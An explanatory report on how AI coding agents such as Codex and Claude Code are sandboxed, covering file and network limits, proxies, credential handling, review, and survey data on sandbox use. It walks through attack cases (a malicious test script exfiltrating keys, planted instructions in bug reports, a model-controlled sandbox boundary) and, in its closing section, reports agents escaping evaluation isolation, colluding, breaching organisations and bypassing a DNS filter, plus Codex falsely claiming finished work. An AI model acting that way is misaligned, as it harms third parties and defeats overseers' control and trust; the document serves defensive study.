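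Codex asks the user about the download and does the rest without asking. With Auto-review, a second agent answers instead of the user. OpenAI notes that turning on Auto-review doesn't widen the writable folders or enable network access.

### What enforces the limits

On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, the system's own sandbox. Codex writes a profile listing the operations to allow or refuse and passes it to `sandbox-exec`, which starts the command under that profile. A developer can also set up a network proxy, which checks outgoing traffic. According to Vaughan, the profile then lets the command connect only to the proxy's ports on the same computer.

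On Linux, the November 2025 version of Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). Landlock lets a program give up access to parts of the disk, for itself and everything it starts. Seccomp filters system calls, so Codex could have the kernel refuse the calls that open network connections.

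In March 2026 OpenAI made bubblewrap the default sandbox for Codex on Linux, according to the change history of the helper program, *codex-linux-sandbox*. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex uses bubblewrap to make the whole disk read-only to the command, except for the project folder, and to give the command a separate network with no outside connection. Codex still applies a seccomp filter and keeps Landlock as a fallback. Bubblewrap can make a folder read-only inside a writable one, whereas a Landlock rule grants access to a folder and everything beneath it.

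Codex makes such exceptions for the folders `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex`. They are inside the project, but they hold settings and scripts that other programs may read or run later, outside the sandbox. An agent that could change them could arrange for code to run without any limits, as Auto-GPT's code could in 2023. But the protection also prevents `git commit`, which saves a change to the project's history, from finishing inside the sandbox, because the command writes to `.git`.

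Commands have no network access by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the setting that enables it gives them unrestricted access on its own. To limit commands to chosen domains, the developer must also turn on a separate proxy feature. A developer who needs only one package library could therefore easily open the whole internet to every command.

OpenAI applies stricter settings to its own staff. They must keep the sandbox on. OpenAI allows traffic to expected domains, blocks a few others, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set these requirements, and users can't override them. This seems wise, because many of OpenAI's staff had written rules allowing any Python program. Some routine commands, such as viewing a proposed change on GitHub, can run outside the sandbox without approval.

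### Claude Code's sandbox and its proxy

Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code on 20 October 2025, alongside a version of Claude Code that runs in the cloud. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the local sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Like Codex's sandbox, it lets commands write only in the working folder, but it sends all network traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox instead of cutting off the network.

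For example, suppose Claude runs `npm install` to fetch a package.

1. The command starts in the sandbox, where its only way out is a connection to the proxy.
2. `npm` asks the proxy for `registry.npmjs.org`, the public package library.
3. The proxy checks that name against the developer's list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, so Claude Code asks the developer.
4. If the developer agrees, the proxy passes the encrypted traffic along without reading it. Claude Code remembers the domain, so later commands can use it without a prompt.

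A proxy that asks the developer to approve each domain suits programming better than a complete network ban. In Codex, for example, package installation fails while the network is off, according to the UT Austin lecture. The proxy's question is also easier to answer, since most people can judge a website's name more quickly than a long shell command. However, the answer also covers later commands that use the same domain for a different purpose.

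Developers turn the sandbox on by typing `/sandbox`, then choose one of two modes. In auto-allow mode, commands inside the sandbox run without a prompt. In regular mode, the same limits apply but the usual prompts remain. Deny rules apply in both modes, and a command to delete the home folder still brings up a prompt. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* notes that in auto-allow mode, a shell command can change a project file without a prompt even when Claude's own editing tool would need one.

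When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask the developer to approve running it again outside. Approval removes both the file and network limits for that command, although it may have needed an exception to only one. It is safer to allow the specific folder or domain and keep the command in the sandbox. Developers can also block these retries with a setting called strict sandbox mode.

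If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, for example because bubblewrap is missing, by default it shows a warning and runs commands without one. A person who has asked for a sandbox may miss the warning and assume they have one, so it would be better to stop with an error, as AutoGen did. Anthropic offers this as an option, `failIfUnavailable`, intended for organisations.

### Tools outside the boundary

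Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Permission rules control Claude's tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages, as well as the tools that MCP servers provide. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the developer's real desktop, with a permission prompt for each application. A developer who wants one boundary around everything can run all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's open-source sandbox software.

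Codex's sandbox also applies to the agent's built-in file operations. Outside services are harder to contain. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks the user before using a connected tool that is labeled destructive. This protection relies on the tool's developer to supply the label, which a malicious or careless developer can leave out.

### What the 84% figure counts

Anthropic introduced its sandbox partly to reduce approval fatigue. It reported that, in internal use, sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%", but didn't say how many people or sessions the figure covers, or over what period. Its staff may also work on projects that fit the sandbox unusually well. More importantly, the figure doesn't measure attacks or accidents prevented. Auto-allow mode removes the prompt for any command that stays inside the sandbox, so the drop mostly reflects how much ordinary work fits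 within the limits. The drop is useful evidence that the sandbox is practical, but the announcement contains no evidence that the reduction is safe.

Anthropic also claimed in the announcement that, with the sandbox, "a compromised Claude Code can't steal your SSH keys" (the files that let a developer log in to other machines). Its user guide, however, describes the sandbox as an incomplete boundary. By default, commands can read almost the whole computer, including the folder where those keys are stored, and only the network limit prevents them from sending the keys elsewhere.

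### A test script that tries to steal a key

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Suppose a developer downloads a package whose test script contains hidden code. When the agent runs the tests, this code tries to read the developer's SSH key and send it to a stranger's server. The file limits in the table block both reading the key and writing outside the project.

| Limits in force | Reading the key | Sending the key | What the script can still do |
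|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Anything the developer's account can do |
| Files only | Fails | Fails, with no key to send | Send out the project's own files |
| Network only | Succeeds | Fails | Change a start-up file, so that its code runs later outside the sandbox |
| Both | Fails | Fails | Damage the project folder |

A script can bypass a sandbox that limits only network access. Many programs, including the shell, run a settings file when they start. If the script can add code to the shell's file, that code will run outside the sandbox the next time the developer opens a terminal window. It can then read the key and send it over the network.

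The defaults in Codex and Claude Code fall between the last two rows. Both block writing outside the project, which protects the start-up file, but allow the script to read the key. The script could then print the key among the test results, which the agent would pass to the model. Planted instructions might then lead the model to put the key into a web address and open that address with a tool the sandbox doesn't cover, so permission rules would have to stop that step.

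It is better to make the key unreadable. Anthropic gives this example for a project's settings file:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

Commands can then read nothing in the home folder except the project. This would be a good default, but it could stop programs from working if they keep files elsewhere in the home folder, and the developer would have to add an exception for each.

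Now suppose the secret is a payment password in the project's `.env` file, and the developer has allowed `github.com` because the agent often needs it. The script can read the password because the file is in the project. It then uploads the password to a repository in the attacker's GitHub account. The kernel and the proxy block neither step, because the developer's settings allow both.

Anthropic warns that domain filtering has the same weakness here as in Claude's hosted sandbox. It adds that a program may sometimes reach a forbidden site by giving the proxy the name of a permitted site on the same hosting network. A company can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect traffic. This prevents more bypasses, but the proxy can then read everything that passes through it, including other people's passwords.

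A simpler remedy is to give the tests a password that works only on a test account. Blocking the agent from reading `.env` would also protect the real password, but any test that needed it would fail.

Developers often keep secrets in environment variables rather than files, and a program passes these variables to each program it starts. Claude Code's sandboxed commands receive them by default, though a setting can remove Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials. By contrast, Barbaste and colleagues found that Gemini CLI removes variables whose names or contents look like credentials before running each command.

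### When the model could move the boundary

A sandbox can also fail if the agent gives the operating system the wrong rules. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* describes such a flaw in Codex CLI versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0. Codex could treat a working folder specified by the model as the writable folder, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. The operating system then enforced the wrong boundary.

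The design assumed that the user set the limits, but in these versions the model could change them. A model misled by planted text could therefore have altered files and run commands wherever the user's account had permission. The flaw didn't affect the network block, so code in the sandbox still couldn't send a stolen file straight to an attacker. But the code could have changed a start-up file that would run later, so the severity score of 8.6 out of 10 seems fair.

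GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) dates the advisory to 19 September 2025. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0 by taking the sandbox boundary from the folder where the user started the session and checking it before use. Auto-GPT had nearly the same flaw in 2023, with filenames the model chose. In both programs, the model supplied a value that looked like an ordinary detail of the task but also determined how far its code could reach.

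### Eleven agents in July 2026

Barbaste and colleagues compared the sandboxes in the eleven agents they studied, as of July 2026. The table's default for Codex comes from OpenAI's documentation.

| Agent | What can confine commands | How it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Bubblewrap, Seatbelt, or restricted permissions on Windows | On by default |
| Claude Code | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt | Opt-in |
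| Gemini CLI | Docker, gVisor, bubblewrap, Seatbelt, or restricted permissions on Windows | Available |
| OpenHands | Containers or a remote machine | Depends on the workspace |
| Mini-SWE-agent | Containers or bubblewrap | Depends on the chosen environment |
| Hermes | Containers or a remote machine | Absent for local commands |
| Pi | Nothing built in | Optional extensions |
| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | Nothing | Absent |

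Gemini CLI's sandbox is probably also opt-in, since Rombaut found earlier in 2026 that the agent ran commands in the ordinary local shell. If so, Codex is the only one of the three large companies' agents discussed here that sandboxes commands by default. Codex is also stronger on Windows, where Claude Code's sandbox works only inside Microsoft's Linux environment, WSL2.

Barbaste and colleagues count a sandbox for several operating systems among the features that need the most code, but the size of a program doesn't explain whether it has one. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, yet neither confines local commands. Hermes blocks a short list of catastrophic commands, such as erasing the disk, even when the user has turned off every prompt. OpenCode parses each shell command to find the files it names. These checks will catch some accidents, but both still depend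 on predicting what a command will do.

Pi's developers leave out a sandbox on principle, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Open Interpreter showed this danger when its E2B option sandboxed Python but left shell commands running on the user's machine. But the danger is a reason to describe a sandbox accurately rather than omit it, and a user who adds nothing to Pi has no protection against a bad command. The work of building a sandbox is also a weaker excuse than it was, because Anthropic released its sandbox code for others to use, and one of Pi's optional extensions is built on it.

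### Who runs a sandbox

There is little evidence on how many developers use these sandboxes. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 80 people before building his own sandbox. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) were running them in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) had never tried it.

Prasakis recruited respondents through his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and forums at Georgia Tech. About a third of the 68 worked in cybersecurity, so he expects the share among developers generally to be much lower. He treats the survey as an informal signal.

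The survey may also have missed people who rely on a sandbox inside their agent. Seven of the 35 who had "never" used one said that their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, the share would rise to

(26 + 7) ÷ 68 = 48.5%.

Some of the 26 respondents who used Codex may also not have known that it had a sandbox, since it is on by default. The 38.2% is probably best understood as the share who had deliberately set up isolation. Among current users, 12 named Docker Sandboxes, a separate product made by the company behind Docker, and 9 named a full virtual machine, which fits this reading.

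Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of a good option, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult (respondents could give more than one reason). This is a strong argument for turning sandboxes on by default, because a better set-up guide won't reach people who have never thought about using one.

Difficulty mattered more to those who had tried. Among the 33 current and former users, 8 complained of having to recreate their tools and logins, 8 of trouble with networking, and 7 of slow or awkward file sharing. Of the 7 who had given up, 6 said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Those numbers are small, and 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

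### What a sandbox costs the developer

Because built-in sandboxes run commands with the developer's own tools in the developer's own folder, they avoid some of these problems, but they cause others. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, the testing program Jest may hang unless the user turns off one feature, and on a Mac the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail to make secure connections. Anthropic advises listing such tools as exceptions, which means they run outside the sandbox.

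Every exception to the sandbox weakens it, and an exception for Docker weakens it most. A program that can control Docker can usually take over the whole computer, because Docker can start a container with access to any folder. An organisation can require all its developers to use the sandbox, but it can't stop them from adding exceptions.

For security, recent versions of Ubuntu also block a kernel feature that bubblewrap needs. OpenAI suggests a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the computer. Anthropic's instructions lift it only for bubblewrap, which is better because installing a sandbox shouldn't make the rest of the system easier to attack.

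Prasakis designed SideKernel to remove the common annoyances. It runs the whole agent in a microVM on a Mac, which confines the agent's file tools as well as its commands and makes a flaw in the Mac's kernel harder to reach. When the developer types one command in a project folder, SideKernel shares that folder with the microVM. It also copies in the user's Claude Code add-ons. The login details stay outside the microVM, where a small proxy adds them to the agent's requests. The agent can still destroy anything in the shared folder.

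In a comparison of five sandboxes, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each offered 19 of 23 features that the survey suggested people wanted, and the other three offered 12. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and he acknowledges the bias. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

The prototype also can't limit network access to a list of allowed domains. A single switch either blocks everything except the Claude service or opens the whole internet. A developer who wants the agent to install one package therefore has to give it unrestricted network access, then remember to block it again.

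## Coding agents moved to remote machines

A sandbox on a developer's own computer has to keep the agent away from everything else stored there. In 2025, four companies released coding agents that ran instead on temporary machines in the companies' clouds. Each machine held a copy of the project and little else belonging to the developer. The agent returned its work as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that somebody can inspect before adding them to the project.

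Three of these agents appeared within five days in May. OpenAI's Codex cloud, which shares a name with its command-line agent, came first. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), it had no internet access while it worked. GitHub's Copilot coding agent followed three days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *At Build, Microsoft introduces GitHub Copilot coding agent* (2025). *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025) announced the public beta of Google's Jules the next day. InfoQ (2025) reported that developers had completed tens of thousands of tasks with Jules by the time it left beta in August. Anthropic released Claude Code on the web in October, together with its local sandbox.

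| Agent | Launch | What the code can reach by default while the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | 16 May 2025 | Nothing outside |
| Copilot coding agent | 19 May 2025 | GitHub and a list of package sources and similar sites |
| Jules | 20 May 2025 | The internet |
| Claude Code on the web | 20 October 2025 | GitHub and a list of package sources, cloud services and similar sites |

The entries for GitHub and Anthropic are based on their current documentation. Jules is the most open of the four. Google's *FAQ* tells users to take the same precautions as on "any public or shared compute surface" and says they are responsible for the code they run.

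### One task from start to finish

Suppose a shop's website shows the wrong delivery date, and a developer asks Codex cloud to fix it.

1. The developer chooses the project on GitHub and describes the fault. OpenAI starts a new container and copies the project into it.
2. A setup script installs the packages that the project needs. During this phase, the container has full internet access and can use any passwords the developer has stored for setup.
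3. OpenAI cuts off the internet and removes those passwords, then hands control to the agent.
4. The agent edits files, runs the tests and corrects its mistakes. OpenAI said at launch that a task typically took between one and 30 minutes.
5. The agent saves its changes and presents a *diff*, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, with a log of the commands it ran.
6. The developer reads the diff, asks for corrections if necessary, and opens a pull request. Once somebody merges it, the new code becomes part of the website.

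The developer makes one decision at the end instead of approving 60 commands. Claude Code on the web works in much the same way. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud* says that it doesn't offer the mode in which a person approves each action. Users can have a classifier review actions, let Claude work without stopping, or ask for a plan first. Running without prompts would be reckless on an unprotected laptop, but here the agent controls a disposable machine.

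The setup phase is the weak point in this sequence. In Codex cloud, a malicious package's installation script, like the one in the altered Nx packages, would run during setup with access to the internet and the stored passwords. The safest approach is therefore to give the setup script a password that can only download packages.

In Claude Code on the web, the network limits also apply during setup. A malicious package can therefore reach less of the internet, but installation fails if the user has turned the network off completely.

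### How this differs from the 2023 interpreter

ChatGPT's Code Interpreter didn't need approval prompts because its sandbox was supposed to hold little of value and keep code from reaching anything outside it. Both conditions hold less well for remote coding agents.

A company's source code may be among its most valuable property, and it often contains secrets. Google advises Jules users never to save passwords or access keys in a project. Removing them from the latest version may not be enough, because when a developer sends a project to Claude Code on the web directly from a laptop, the upload normally includes the project's history, which may still contain them.

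Anthropic tries to keep some secrets out of such uploads. On Mac and Linux, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names like `.env`. On Windows, it uploads those changes if Git already tracks the file. A developer who moves between these systems could easily miss the difference and reasonably expect the same protection on both.

Text written by outsiders also reaches these agents through bug reports, packages and the project's own files. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* describes two defences. The agent responds only to people who have permission to change the project, and GitHub filters out characters that a human reader wouldn't see. These measures stop a stranger from giving the agent orders directly. But a team member can still assign it a stranger's bug report, and a visible instruction may look like part of the report.

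The largest difference from the 2023 interpreter is the output. The interpreter usually gave its user an answer or a chart, and the program that made it could disappear with the session. A coding agent produces code that will run on developers' laptops and company servers, often with far more permissions than it had in the sandbox.

### Codex cloud gets the internet

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), its safety report on Codex, explains the original ban on internet access. Without a connection, an agent couldn't send the project to a stranger or delete a remote database, whether it had been misled or had made a mistake. A customer also couldn't use Codex to attack other people's systems. And because the agent wouldn't encounter malicious web pages, planted text could reach it only through the project, its packages and the environment the user had set up.

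OpenAI also trained the model to ignore planted instructions, and it ignored them in 98% of test cases. One of the report's examples is an instruction to give "HACKED!" as the final answer. Ignoring that is much easier than ignoring text that looks like a sensible part of the job, so the result is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker.

On 3 June 2025, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI let users turn on internet access while the agent worked. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the risks as prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, malware or vulnerable code, and use of material with licence restrictions. Access remains off by default. A user who turns it on can allow every site, specific domains, or a preset list of 71 domains commonly used for programming.

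Users can also restrict the agent to the kinds of web request that normally fetch information, which blocks ordinary uploads. But a request that fetches a page can still carry private data in its address, as the 2023 leak from ChatGPT showed.

Willison thought OpenAI's approach was sensible. It is a good compromise because the safest version is the default, and users who need one package library can allow just that. The preset list is less careful because it includes GitHub, which is also a weak point in Claude's hosted sandbox.

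Claude Code on the web has the same problem on a larger scale, since its default list of allowed addresses covers whole families of Amazon and Google cloud addresses, where anyone can rent storage. In *Claude Code for web*, Willison (2025) was "a little bit nervous" about a list with dozens of entries. Anthropic warns that even with the network switched off, Claude Code can still contact Anthropic's own service, which may let data out, so Willison went slightly too far in thinking that people who switched it off had nothing to worry about.

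GitHub gave users similar choices in July 2025, letting them add sites to the list Copilot can reach, remove the recommended ones or turn the firewall off (GitHub, 2025). Since April 2026, an organisation can set these rules for all its projects, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), which uses the agent's newer name. By default, each project still has its own rules.

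When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. Without this warning, a reviewer might never learn that an installation script had tried to contact an unknown server. But GitHub acknowledges that the firewall doesn't cover the setup steps or MCP servers, and that a sophisticated attack may bypass it.

### A login the agent can use but not read

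An agent needs access to GitHub to deliver its work. If the developer's access token were on the agent's machine, malicious code could copy it and use it later from another computer. Anthropic avoids this with a *credential proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that adds the token to requests it accepts.

1. Git, inside the sandbox, has a limited credential for the proxy instead of the developer's GitHub token.
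2. When the agent sends its changes, they go to the proxy with this credential.
3. The proxy checks both. At launch, Anthropic gave the example of checking that the changes were going only to the branch chosen for the session.
4. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the changes to GitHub.

Code in the sandbox can't read the token, but it can still use the token through the proxy, so the protection depends on which requests the proxy blocks. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the proxy blocks branch deletion and returns a project's data only if the user has attached that project to the session. But it "doesn't limit which branches a push can update".

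That is looser than the check Anthropic described at launch. A misled agent could put unreviewed code on the project's main branch if the user's account can change that branch and no GitHub rule protects it. Anthropic tells users to set such a rule. Copilot's default is safer because it can send changes only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`.

Anthropic's *network secrets* extend the idea to other services. A user stores a key for a payment service, for example, and a proxy adds it after a request has left the agent's machine. Malicious code can't steal the key, but during the session it can still use the payment service with whatever permissions the key has.

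Users can also undo the protection by putting a GitHub token in an environment variable, where every command the agent runs can read it. Codex cloud removes stored secrets before the agent starts. This is more secure, but the agent can't test anything that needs them.

### Review becomes the boundary

The sandbox confines new code only until someone merges it. After that, protection depends mainly on the reviewer having caught any problems. OpenAI said at launch that users must "manually review and validate all agent-generated code" before running it or adding it to a project.

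Suppose an agent has reorganised a website's account pages, and this is one of its changes:

```diff
-if user.is_admin and session.is_valid:
+if user.is_admin or session.is_valid:
     show_customer_records()
```

The edit removed the administrator check, so anyone with a valid session can now see customer records. The project's tests will still pass if they cover only administrator logins. A sandbox would normally allow the edit, because the user asked the agent to change this file.

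A careful reviewer has a good chance of catching this, because the diff shows the old and new lines together. It also shows accidents such as a deleted folder. The original project is still intact on GitHub.

A diff, like an approval prompt, doesn't show the code inside a new package. A change to an agent's settings file can look routine but run a command on the next developer's laptop. Before any changes are pushed to GitHub, Claude's diff view may also omit edits made by a command, such as a program that reformats files. Reviewing the finished pull request avoids that gap.

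The agent's summary is a poor substitute for the diff. In early testing, Codex often claimed to have completed impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. OpenAI's training raised the share of invented test cases in which it correctly admitted failure from 15% to 85%, but it still failed to do so in about one case in seven. Codex links its claims to the files and command output behind them, so a reviewer can check whether the tests passed.

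The amount of code to review is a harder problem. OpenAI suggested assigning well-defined tasks to several agents at once. If six agents each change 300 lines, the developer has to read 1,800 lines that they didn't write. People paid less attention to approval prompts as the prompts accumulated, and reviewers may well tire in the same way. Smaller tasks help because they give the reviewer a narrow question to answer each time.

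According to GitHub's *Meet the new coding agent* (2025), the person who assigns a task to Copilot can't also give the required approval. Otherwise, one developer could use an agent to get around a rule that a second person must check every change. The protection works only if the project has such a rule, and it doesn't help somebody working alone.

Automated checks can do part of the work. According to GitHub, Copilot scans its own code for security problems, gets a review from another GitHub model feature, and tries to fix any problems found before finishing the pull request. GitHub extended its automatic scans to Claude and Codex agents working on its platform (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). The scans look for known kinds of vulnerability, packages with reported flaws, and passwords left in the code, all of which people easily overlook. They are less likely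 to catch the account-page change, because nothing in the code shows who ought to see customer records.

### Code that runs before the review

Review protects a project only if the code stays inside the sandbox until the review is over. Many projects automatically build and test every pull request on machines that may hold passwords for publishing the software. GitHub therefore doesn't run these jobs on Copilot's pull requests until someone with permission to change the project approves the run. That person should look at the changes first, since approval lets the new code run outside the sandbox.

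Claude Code's auto-fix feature answers reviewers' comments and repairs failed tests. Its replies appear under the user's name, with a label. In some projects, a comment containing a certain command makes another program update live systems. Anthropic warns that Claude's replies could trigger such updates, and suggests turning auto-fix off in those projects. The warning is sensible, because an agent allowed only to comment could set off an action that nobody had reviewed.

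Reviewers can make the same mistake by hand. A developer who downloads the agent's branch to try it on a laptop runs unreviewed code with their account's full permissions. It is safer to try it in another sandbox.

### Local containers, microVMs and remote machines

A developer who wants the whole agent inside a boundary has three main choices.

| Where the agent runs | What it protects | What code inside can still harm | What it costs |
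|---|---|---|---|
| Local container | Files on the computer that the user hasn't shared | The shared project, any login inside, and the host if the kernel has a flaw | Building and maintaining the container |
| Local microVM | The same files, with a separate kernel | The shared project and any login inside | Some of the computer's memory and disk, plus setup |
| Remote machine | The developer's computer | The copied project, and anything the agent can change on GitHub | Giving the provider a copy, and working without local tools and settings |

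Anthropic recommends a virtual machine when an organisation requires a separate kernel. For most developers, though, the contents of the environment matter more than how strongly it is isolated. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login. It advises running Codex this way only with trusted projects.

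A remote machine doesn't contain the developer's home folder or old passwords, so there is no temptation to share them with the agent. Remote machines suit a stranger's project particularly well, but they are less convenient for work that depends on the developer's own tools. A remote Claude session has about 4 processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk, which may be too little for a large build. It receives only the settings saved in the project. There is no separate charge for the machine, but the work counts towards the user's subscription limits.

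Running a coding agent locally protects privacy only partly. Anthropic points out that the files Claude reads go to the model's provider wherever the agent runs. A remote session gives the provider the whole project, not just the parts the agent opens. Organisations that object to this can run Claude's cloud sessions on machines they manage, but they have to provide the isolation, network limits and Git logins themselves.

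### The July 2026 incidents

All of these remote services rely on the provider to confine the model's actions. Two disclosures in July 2026 gave reason to doubt that providers could always do this. Both concerned evaluations of models' hacking abilities, not customers' coding sessions.

Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

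METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) the following month. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

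OpenAI's isolation didn't stop the agents from reaching one another or an outside company. Its monitoring was also too slow, identifying the agents a week after the attack ended. A provider that runs many agents at once can't judge its isolation by testing one agent alone.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model, Mythos 5, put a malicious package on the public library of Python packages, and it ran on 15 systems. The tests had been wrongly assumed to be closed off from real targets.

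These evaluations used hacking tasks, so they don't measure how often an agent would attack anyone while repairing a website. They are still relevant to remote coding agents because they tested whether two of the companies selling such agents could keep a capable model within its intended limits.

OpenAI paused part of its model training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

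OpenAI's safeguards failed again on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS lookups and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The gap that Check Point found in ChatGPT's interpreter, which OpenAI had finished closing seven months earlier, also involved DNS lookups.
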